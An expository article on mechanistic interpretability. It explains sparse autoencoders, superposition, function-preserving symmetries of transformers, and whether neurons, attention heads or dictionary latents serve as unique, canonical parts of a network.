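# Non-uniqueness of the parts found by decomposing neural networks

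## Transformers, features and dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network by what happens inside it. Most of its methods begin by dividing the network into parts small enough for a person to describe one at a time. Some parts are units the designers built in, such as single neurons, and others are patterns that a second program finds in the network's internal activity. Researchers have divided the same networks in several ways and got different lists of parts. An explanation that cites a particular part is weaker if an equally good method would not find that part.

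Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give a clear example of such disagreement. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds another network's internal activity from a long list of learned elements, using only a few at a time. Both SAEs had 32,768 elements and saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the seed, the number that sets the random starting weights.

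Only 42% of the elements in one list had a counterpart in the other. Some pairs matched closely, such as the elements in each list for adverbs of frequency like "often". But the first list also had an element for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner was active on stray characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The country-name element had a consistent meaning, since its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the element would be active. Perhaps the second run missed something in the network, or the first run produced an element that corresponds to nothing in it, or both lists are legitimate ways of dividing the same activity.

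### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that the network's layers then change. The numbers at a given place in the network are its activations there. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so activations have directions and angles between them.

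*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of transformers that interpretability researchers still use. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

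A layer adds two sorts of contribution to the residual stream. The first comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the token at position *i*, a head computes weights *a*ᵢⱼ, which sum to 1, over the current and earlier positions *j*, and adds the vector O · Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ V*x*ⱼ to the residual stream. The vector at position *j* is *x*ⱼ, the matrix V selects what to take from it, and the matrix O determines where in the residual stream the result goes. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Each head works in a comparatively small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

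The other contribution comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

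A transformer's architecture singles out the axes of its neurons but not those of its residual stream. If the residual stream's axes are rotated and every matrix connected to it is adjusted to match, the network computes exactly what it did before, setting aside a normalisation step, so the original axes were arbitrary. The same change to the neurons' axes would alter the result, because ReLU acts on each axis separately. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. Since the residual stream has no such basis, the architecture doesn't indicate which of its directions are the parts, and any list of them has to come from another source.

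### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that researchers suppose the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. The field has no agreed formal definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions without committing to any. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still listed the nature of features among the most significant open questions. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. That definition allows several different structures to correspond to one concept.

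Most methods make a stronger assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

*x* ≈ *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + *z*₃*w*₃ + …

where *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *z*ᵢ is how strongly it is present. Working out whether a text is in French may take a complicated calculation. The hypothesis concerns only the last step, from the strengths of the features to the activations. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found representations that it does not describe well.

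Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so each neuron cannot be treated as a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular.

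### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example of this is a plane that holds three features, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The three directions have length 1 and stand 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU to set negative values to zero.

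| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activation vector | Dot products with the three directions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, recovery is perfect. The overlap between directions produces false readings of −0.5 for the two absent features, but ReLU sets these to zero. Two features present together are each recovered at half strength. All three together cancel, so no decoder could distinguish that input from an empty one.

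The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each of the three appears independently on 1% of inputs, about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional errors.

Each coordinate in this example responds to more than one feature. The first coordinate is positive for the first feature and negative for the other two, and the second is positive for the second feature and negative for the third. Both coordinates are therefore polysemantic if we treat them as the parts of this system.

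With more dimensions, directions can overlap much less. By the Welch bound, among *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of size √((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))) or more. For three directions in a plane, the bound is exactly 0.5, so the 120° arrangement is the best possible. For 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia 160M's residual stream, the bound falls to about 0.036.

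Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained a small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles.

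That result shows superposition in a toy network whose features the experimenters had chosen. Finding polysemantic neurons in a language model is not enough to show superposition there, because polysemanticity has other causes. Shi and colleagues point to the simplest, which is rotation. If two features at right angles in a plane are rotated 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions do not overlap.

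Bricken and colleagues give another reason neurons can be polysemantic, which does not involve superposition. In their example, one on-off neuron represents four equally common features that exclude one another, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

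### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, finding the features means working through the table above in reverse. We start with only the activation vectors, many of them, and look for a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of just a few. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing have worked on this problem, called sparse coding or dictionary learning, since the 1990s. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has more entries than the space has dimensions.

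Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. They reasoned that if some directions are meaningful, there may be a basic set from which the more complex ones are built. They took no side on whether a network is really composed of these basic directions or whether they are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that similar results from different models counted in favour of the first view.

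An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of strengths *z*, most of them zero, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂* of the original:

*z* = σ(E*x* + *b*)

*x̂* = D*z* + *c*

E and D are matrices, *b* and *c* are constant vectors, and σ is a function that keeps the strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each entry of *z* belongs to one latent. A latent consists of a rule for when it is active, which comes from its row of E, its entry in *b* and the function σ, and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction, which is its column of D. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss of the form

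‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λS(*z*)

averaged over the training data. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S is a penalty that grows as *z* becomes less sparse, and λ sets how much weight it carries. The formula contains nothing about meaning, and nothing about whether later layers of the network make any use of a latent's direction. Two dictionaries with the same loss are equally good by the only standard that training applies.

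The common types of SAE differ in how they make *z* sparse. The ReLU type with an L1 penalty uses ReLU for σ and the sum of the strengths for S. This penalty drives weak latents to zero but also shrinks the strong ones. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The early SAEs on language models used the L1 penalty. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 type now serves mainly as a baseline, and researchers most often report TopK and JumpReLU SAEs for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters.

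Two numbers describe an SAE's size. Dictionary size is the number of latents it has, and L0 is the average number active on one input. The two can vary largely independently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The largest had 98,304 latents, 128 times as many as the smallest, which had 768. From the smallest to the largest, L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9, while reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

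Much of the literature calls latents "features". Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings, and the distinction is important here. Anyone can check that a latent is active on Korean text by inspecting its activations. The further claim that the network itself represents Korean text as a single unit, along that latent's direction, is in dispute.

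### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Shuffling them, while keeping each rule with its direction, doesn't change the function the SAE computes, but a position-by-position comparison of the original and shuffled versions would show almost no agreement. Comparing two dictionaries therefore requires first deciding which latent in one corresponds to which latent in the other.

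The standard measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Many studies count two latents as a match when the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46°. This standard is demanding in 768 dimensions, though it would be loose in a plane. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, and the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would reach only about 0.15. The Supreme Court latent and its assigned partner scored 0.10, roughly what chance would give. The two latents for adverbs of frequency scored 0.97.

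Paulo and Belrose paired their latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A simpler method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a neighbour. The choice seems to matter little, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got sets of matched latents with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

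The rule for counting matches has a larger effect. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count and two less strict measures: the average of the best cosines, and the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. The same pair of dictionaries can therefore have three different agreement scores.

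The threshold is also a judgement call. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for their GPT-2 dictionaries but chose 0.4, based on exploratory analysis, for a set trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The threshold is less arbitrary for Pythia because the cosine similarities fall into two clumps, one high and one low, with fewer pairs in between.

Comparing decoder directions needs no data and is a fair guide to behaviour. In two of the GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that for pairs of latents with a cosine above 0.5, similarity of direction closely tracked similarity of activity on actual text. But the method compares latents one at a time, so two dictionaries that cover the same region of the space with different sets of directions can score badly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many of the latents that fail to reappear under a new seed lie in such a shared region.

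### Canonical units

To avoid these disagreements, a dictionary would have to consist of what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic. Units are unique if there is only one such list of them, apart from trivial variants such as a different order. They are complete if the list includes every feature that an account of the network needs. They are atomic if they do not divide into smaller units of the same sort.

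Completeness and atomicity are separate requirements. Leask and colleagues illustrate atomicity with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with one. The larger dictionary is complete but not atomic, because its "blue square" latent can be divided into blue and square. It is also sparser, so a loss that penalises active latents favours it. The six-latent dictionary without its "triangle" latent would be atomic but incomplete.

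Uniqueness can fail even when the other two demands are met. For example, north and east together describe every displacement on a map, and so do north-east and north-west. Both pairs are complete, and neither is a finer division than the other.

Experiments that vary the random seed, such as the one on Pythia, test the demand for uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, and they tested atomicity by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They concluded that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and said they were uncertain whether such units exist.

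Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, have since argued the opposite about uniqueness and atomicity. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of features, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, then no other comparably economical dictionary fits the activations exactly. They also trained SAEs of many sizes on two models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents.

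The 70% figure compares SAEs of different sizes, while the 42% from Pythia compares SAEs trained with different seeds, on a different kind of model, so the two do not contradict each other. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a small SAE will recover the most common atomic features and miss rarer ones. Finding new features in a larger SAE is therefore evidence that the smaller SAE is incomplete, but not that its latents are non-atomic.

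## Neurons and attention heads as parts

Researchers can identify neurons and attention heads without the second training run that an SAE's latents require. The network's designers lay them out before training begins, so any two researchers who open the same model find the same list. This uniqueness meets one of the three requirements for canonical units. It is much less clear that each neuron or head does one recognisable job.

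### Changes that leave the function intact

Many different settings of a transformer's weights compute exactly the same function. The weight changes that preserve this function show which axes are arbitrary and which form a privileged basis.

Rotating the residual stream is one such change, provided the matrices that read from it undo the rotation. The table shows one neuron in a two-dimensional example. The rotation is about 53°, so (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) becomes (−0.8, 0.6).

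| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the neuron | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Neuron's input weights | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Dot product, then ReLU | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron's output weights | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Residual stream after the neuron | (4, 1) | (1.6, 3.8) |
| Weights for scoring one possible next token | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Score of that token | 5 | 5 |

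The rotation changes every vector but leaves the neuron's activation and the token's score the same. The neuron writes only to the first coordinate in the original version and to both coordinates in the rotated one. So "this neuron writes to coordinate 1" describes the choice of axes, not what the network does.

The same trick fails on the neurons' own axes. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 4 and −1, which ReLU turns into 4 and 0. If we rotate the inputs first, they become 3.2 and 2.6. ReLU leaves both unchanged because they are positive, so rotating back gives 4 and −1 instead of 4 and 0. No adjustment to the next matrix corrects this for all inputs.

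Neurons do allow some smaller changes. We can reorder them, and with ReLU we can also triple a neuron's input weights and divide its output weights by three. Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and only one of them passes through the nonlinear function. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that we can multiply the other reading by any nonzero number if we divide the output weights by the same number. A negative number flips the neuron's sign. So the architecture determines each neuron's axis, but not its position, and often not its scale or sign.

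Attention heads have far more internal freedom. A head's output depends on O and V only through their product OV, which equals (OM⁻¹)(MV) for any invertible matrix M. We can therefore rotate, stretch or shear the head's value vectors V*x*ⱼ, provided O undoes the change. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that this is possible because no nonlinear function acts on the individual coordinates between V and O.

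The attention weights come from two further matrices, Q and K. The head scores each position *j* by the dot product of a query Q*x*ᵢ with a key K*x*ⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total. Multiplying Q by an invertible matrix M and K by the inverse transpose of M leaves every score unchanged, so the coordinates inside a head are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

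Two common components restrict these freedoms. One is the normalisation step before each layer, which rescales the residual stream. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, so it allows any rotation. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore allows only rotations that keep that direction fixed. No rotation of the plane in the table above would qualify, but in 768 dimensions any rotation within the 767 dimensions perpendicular to that direction is still allowed. *SliceGPT* (2024) describes how to convert a LayerNorm network into an equivalent RMSNorm one, which makes any rotation allowed again.

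The other is rotary position encoding, which many current models use to represent word order. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. A further rotation of the queries and keys preserves the scores only if applying it before or after these position-dependent rotations gives the same result. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations that meet this condition are those that rotate each pair separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of adjustable angles from 2,016 to 32. Rotary encoding is not applied to the value vectors, so they keep their full freedom.

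| Place in the network | Changes that leave the output the same | What the architecture singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation | No axes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Any rotation that keeps the all-ones direction | One direction |
| Neurons | Reordering; some rescaling | Each neuron's axis |
| Values inside a head | Any invertible change of coordinates | No axes |
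| Queries and keys inside a head | Any invertible change; with rotary encoding, only changes within each pair | No axes; with rotary encoding, a set of planes |
| Heads in a layer | Reordering | Each head |

Ignoring these freedoms leads to errors. Karasan applied 25 such rotations to five language models and confirmed that the outputs stayed the same. But a standard statistical procedure for counting the significant components of the activations gave a different count for 79% of the texts in the median comparison. The procedure shuffles each coordinate separately to estimate what chance would produce, so the count depends on the axes.

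The importance of a head may not be well defined even when the head is. Researchers often rank heads by the size of their gradients, meaning how strongly the network's error responds to small changes in a head's weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied each head's query matrix by a number and divided its key matrix by the same number. This changes the head's gradients but not its behaviour, and Kim proves that suitable choices of these numbers can put the heads in any order. In one small language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, two equivalent versions gave lists of 22 heads to remove that differed in four heads. Accuracy after removal was 94.84% with one list and 50.92%, about chance, with the other. Measuring how the output changes when a head is removed avoids the problem.

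### Axes that training singles out

Training can give special standing to axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes had no special standing, a strong feature would normally be spread over many coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. A typical layer of this model had 20 to 60 coordinates with such outlying values.

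They measured the effect by kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If the axes are arbitrary, kurtosis should be about 3. It was far higher in the model's own axes, and it dropped to 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike made no difference to the kurtosis. Rotating the finished model, as in the table above, barely changed its error.

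Elhage and colleagues then trained new models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the original but had no outliers in the stream. Adam, the usual training algorithm, is tentatively thought to cause the outliers. It adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights happen to be stored.

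The outlier coordinates are a privileged basis that the network doesn't need. Their statistical pattern is real, and a search for special axes would find them, but models trained without them did equally well. Special axes alone are therefore weak evidence that a network is divided by function.

Separate training runs also appear to end up with different axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia 70M trained with different seeds. An SAE trained on the residual stream of one copy reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two copies. With it, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance, depending on the location in the network, so much of the apparent difference in content was a difference in coordinates.

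### Single neurons against random directions

During training, the nonlinear function favors lining up features with neurons, because a feature on a neuron's own axis can pass through ReLU without interference. Early evidence, however, was against such alignment. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that individual units in the high layers of image-recognition networks were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. They suggested that the meaning lay in the space of activations as a whole.

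*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) directly tested that conclusion. The study compared the image regions where each unit of a network was active with regions that people had labelled with concepts. Randomly rotating the axes significantly reduced the number of good matches, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion implied that the number would stay about the same. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched better than the best rotated direction.

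The later test is more convincing because it scores every direction against the same labels, whereas a person looking through example images can often find a theme even for a random direction. But the test can only detect concepts on its list, and a good match doesn't show that the unit responds to nothing else.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made a much more detailed case for particular neurons. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. The incoming weights showed how the network built each detector from simpler line and curve detectors, and neurons in later layers used the results to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights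 by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence because it covers what activates each neuron, how the network computes its response and what later layers use that response for.

The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualisations of what excites it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a property they all share. Such neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

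Superposition would produce neurons like this. In some of Elhage, Hume and colleagues' toy models with a ReLU hidden layer, each neuron represented one feature when features were common. As features became rarer, neurons came to represent several. The neurons' axes were privileged throughout, so a privileged basis can encourage one feature per neuron but can't guarantee it.

Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to treat directions as the basic units instead. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that making an activation vector longer can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so one direction may have different effects at different strengths. Most researchers accepted this drawback. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* gives the usual argument against going back to neurons, which is that interpretable features typically combine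 so many neurons that an explanation in terms of neurons would be too large to use.

### How few neurons a circuit needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, tested that argument in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of parts that are enough to produce a behaviour, in this case agreement between subject and verb. For example, after "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some of the harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

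They gave each neuron the score

(*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)) · ∂*m*/∂*v*

where *v*(*x*) is its activation on the original sentence, *v*(*x*′) is its activation when the subject changes from plural to singular or back, and *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. The derivative estimates how much *m* changes with the neuron's activation. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same amount, so this score avoids the flaw that Kim found in raw gradients. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores.

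To test a circuit C, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and computed

faithfulness = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, in which case a value of 0 is ideal, because it means that nothing important lies outside.

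About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, with a neuron counted separately at each token position. Circuits of SAE latents had to be about the same size to do this. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, neurons were again competitive with SAEs, and a larger SAE dictionary made no significant difference.

According to Arora and colleagues, neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the wrong coordinates. They took the MLP's output after its second matrix had mapped it back to the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. Using the neurons' activations, one step earlier, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Only a linear map separates the two descriptions, so the contrast shows how much the choice of axes can matter. The researchers propose that the neurons' privileged basis explains the gap. This is plausible, although the two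 places also differ in their number of coordinates.

A better way of estimating the derivative closed the rest of the gap. The researchers held the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values, which let them compute the scores in one backward pass. With the older method, which averages gradients over a series of intermediate activations, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. The comparison between two kinds of parts therefore depends partly on how researchers rank the parts.

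A second experiment examined what the neurons in a circuit mean. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

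These results refute the claim that neuron circuits must be enormous, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. A test on subject–verb agreement measures only what a neuron contributes to that task. One of the circuit's neurons takes negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another neuron, in the "say Austin" group, responds to words ending in "un".

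A small set of neurons can also have many connections. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections for a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically sorts neurons into groups and writes a description of each group, so in practice the unit of explanation is again a set of neurons assembled by a second program.

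Neurons still have one clear advantage over SAE latents. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so an explanation built from its latents has to include an error term that nobody can interpret. Neurons leave no such error because they are the activations. Together with the Transluce result, this makes neurons a sensible baseline, and a dictionary should explain something that small groups of neurons do not.

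### Why the softmax separates heads

The outputs of a layer's heads are added together, so it isn't obvious that the boundaries between heads mean anything. If two heads always had the same attention weights, we could divide their combined matrix O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ between them in many ways without changing the output. Each head has its own softmax, which prevents this. For example, suppose a token can attend to two earlier positions, and one head scores them 4 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 0. The heads' weights on the first position are 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. If we average the scores first, we get 2 and 0, and the weight is 0.88. Mixing two heads before the softmax therefore gives a different result from mixing them after it, just as rotating neurons before ReLU gives a different result from rotating them after it.

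Heads are also convenient to study because each has a pattern of attention that shows where it takes information from, and a separate output that researchers can remove or replace. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used both in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced this prediction to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups by role. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this on, so that later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

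The result is more informative than a list of important components because it explains the behaviour as a sequence of steps and predicts what should happen when one of them fails. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks also work as units for the same task in Llama 3.1. Arora and colleagues report results on a benchmark that measures the gap between the full model's performance and that of circuits of many sizes, where a perfect score is 0. Random circuits scored 0.74, and circuits found by the best methods scored 0.01.

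The best methods choose individual connections between components. Two methods that keep or remove whole components scored 0.19 and 0.29. The difference may mean that only some of a head's connections serve the task, although the two kinds of circuit are hard to compare at equal size.

More evidence comes from the weights alone. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, which lets a model continue a repeated phrase. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how strongly each head can respond to rotary position encoding, using a number that stays the same under the changes of coordinates described above. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this number's rank correlation with induction behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74. A quantity that belongs to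 the head as a whole thus helps predict the head's behaviour without running any text through the model, although correlations of that size leave much of the variation unexplained.

### One job in several heads, several jobs in one

Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 also gives a reason to doubt that heads are the right units. When they removed the name movers, the model's performance hardly fell. Other heads that had contributed little until then, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead. Removing a head and measuring the damage can therefore greatly understate what the head normally does, and no fixed set of heads is responsible for copying the name.

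McCann saw a job spread over extra attention heads in a much smaller network, trained to keep track of nested brackets. A solution designed by hand needed three heads, but an automatic search for the trained network's circuit kept six of its eight. The network may divide the same steps among more heads, or it may use a different algorithm from the hand-designed one.

The structure of an attention head gives reason to expect such sharing, because what the head copies from a token depends on that token and not on the token it copies to. Suppose a head learns to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In both cases it attends to "keep" and adds the same vector O V*x*, up to a scale, so it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described such errors in their 2021 framework.

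Two heads can avoid the error. The layer adds *a*₁**u**₁ + *a*₂**u**₂, where **u**₁ and **u**₂ are the vectors that the heads copy from "keep", and the attention weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ depend on the later word. The weights (1, 0) give one completion and (0, 1) another. A third word can have the weights (0.5, 0.5) and get a third completion, halfway between the other two, which neither head produces alone. The two heads carry three patterns, much as two neurons can carry three features. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan (2023) studied this possibility in toy models under the name attention head superposition.

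Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on attention outputs suggest that attention heads in real models often have more than one role. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE latents to examine every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. The estimate relies on people's judgement of examples and assumes that the latents are a fair guide to what the heads do. But even if it were off by a large amount, most heads would still have more than one role.

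In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced an attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. The replacement contained narrower and cleaner versions of known types of head, including induction heads, and was particularly useful for features that several of the original heads compute together. Methods that divide the weights also find pieces that span several heads.

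The replacement heads are easier to interpret than the originals, but they are not part of the original network. Researchers choose how many heads to use and how sparsely they activate, then train them, as they do with an SAE. Any doubt about whether a dictionary's latents are unique therefore also applies to these heads.

### From architecture to function

An untrained transformer has the same neurons, heads and privileged basis as the trained model but can't do any of the trained model's tasks, so these architectural divisions don't determine which features the network will represent or where. They do rule out some explanations. A claim about one coordinate of the residual stream or of a head's value vectors needs a separate reason for choosing that axis, while a claim about a neuron or a head at least refers to something that a change of coordinates can't remove.

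Networks with different numbers of neurons can compute the same function. For example, we can replace one neuron with two copies that have the same input weights and each output weight halved, without changing the function the network computes. The function alone therefore doesn't determine how many parts there are.

How closely neurons and attention heads match recognisable concepts or functions depends partly on training, which researchers can change. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that neurons and heads often fail to correspond to functional roles in ordinary networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a way to improve the match. The researchers trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections and the network had less opportunity to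 spread a feature over many neurons. In the circuits for simple tasks, neurons and even coordinates of the residual stream often corresponded to natural concepts. Making the weights sparser made these models easier to interpret but less capable.

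## When a sparse decomposition has only one answer

A transformer computes the same function after a rotation of its residual stream, so the function alone cannot pick out particular directions in it. Similarly, many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to trivial changes such as reordering. Researchers in signal processing worked out conditions for identifiability in the 2000s, and several recent papers apply them to SAEs.

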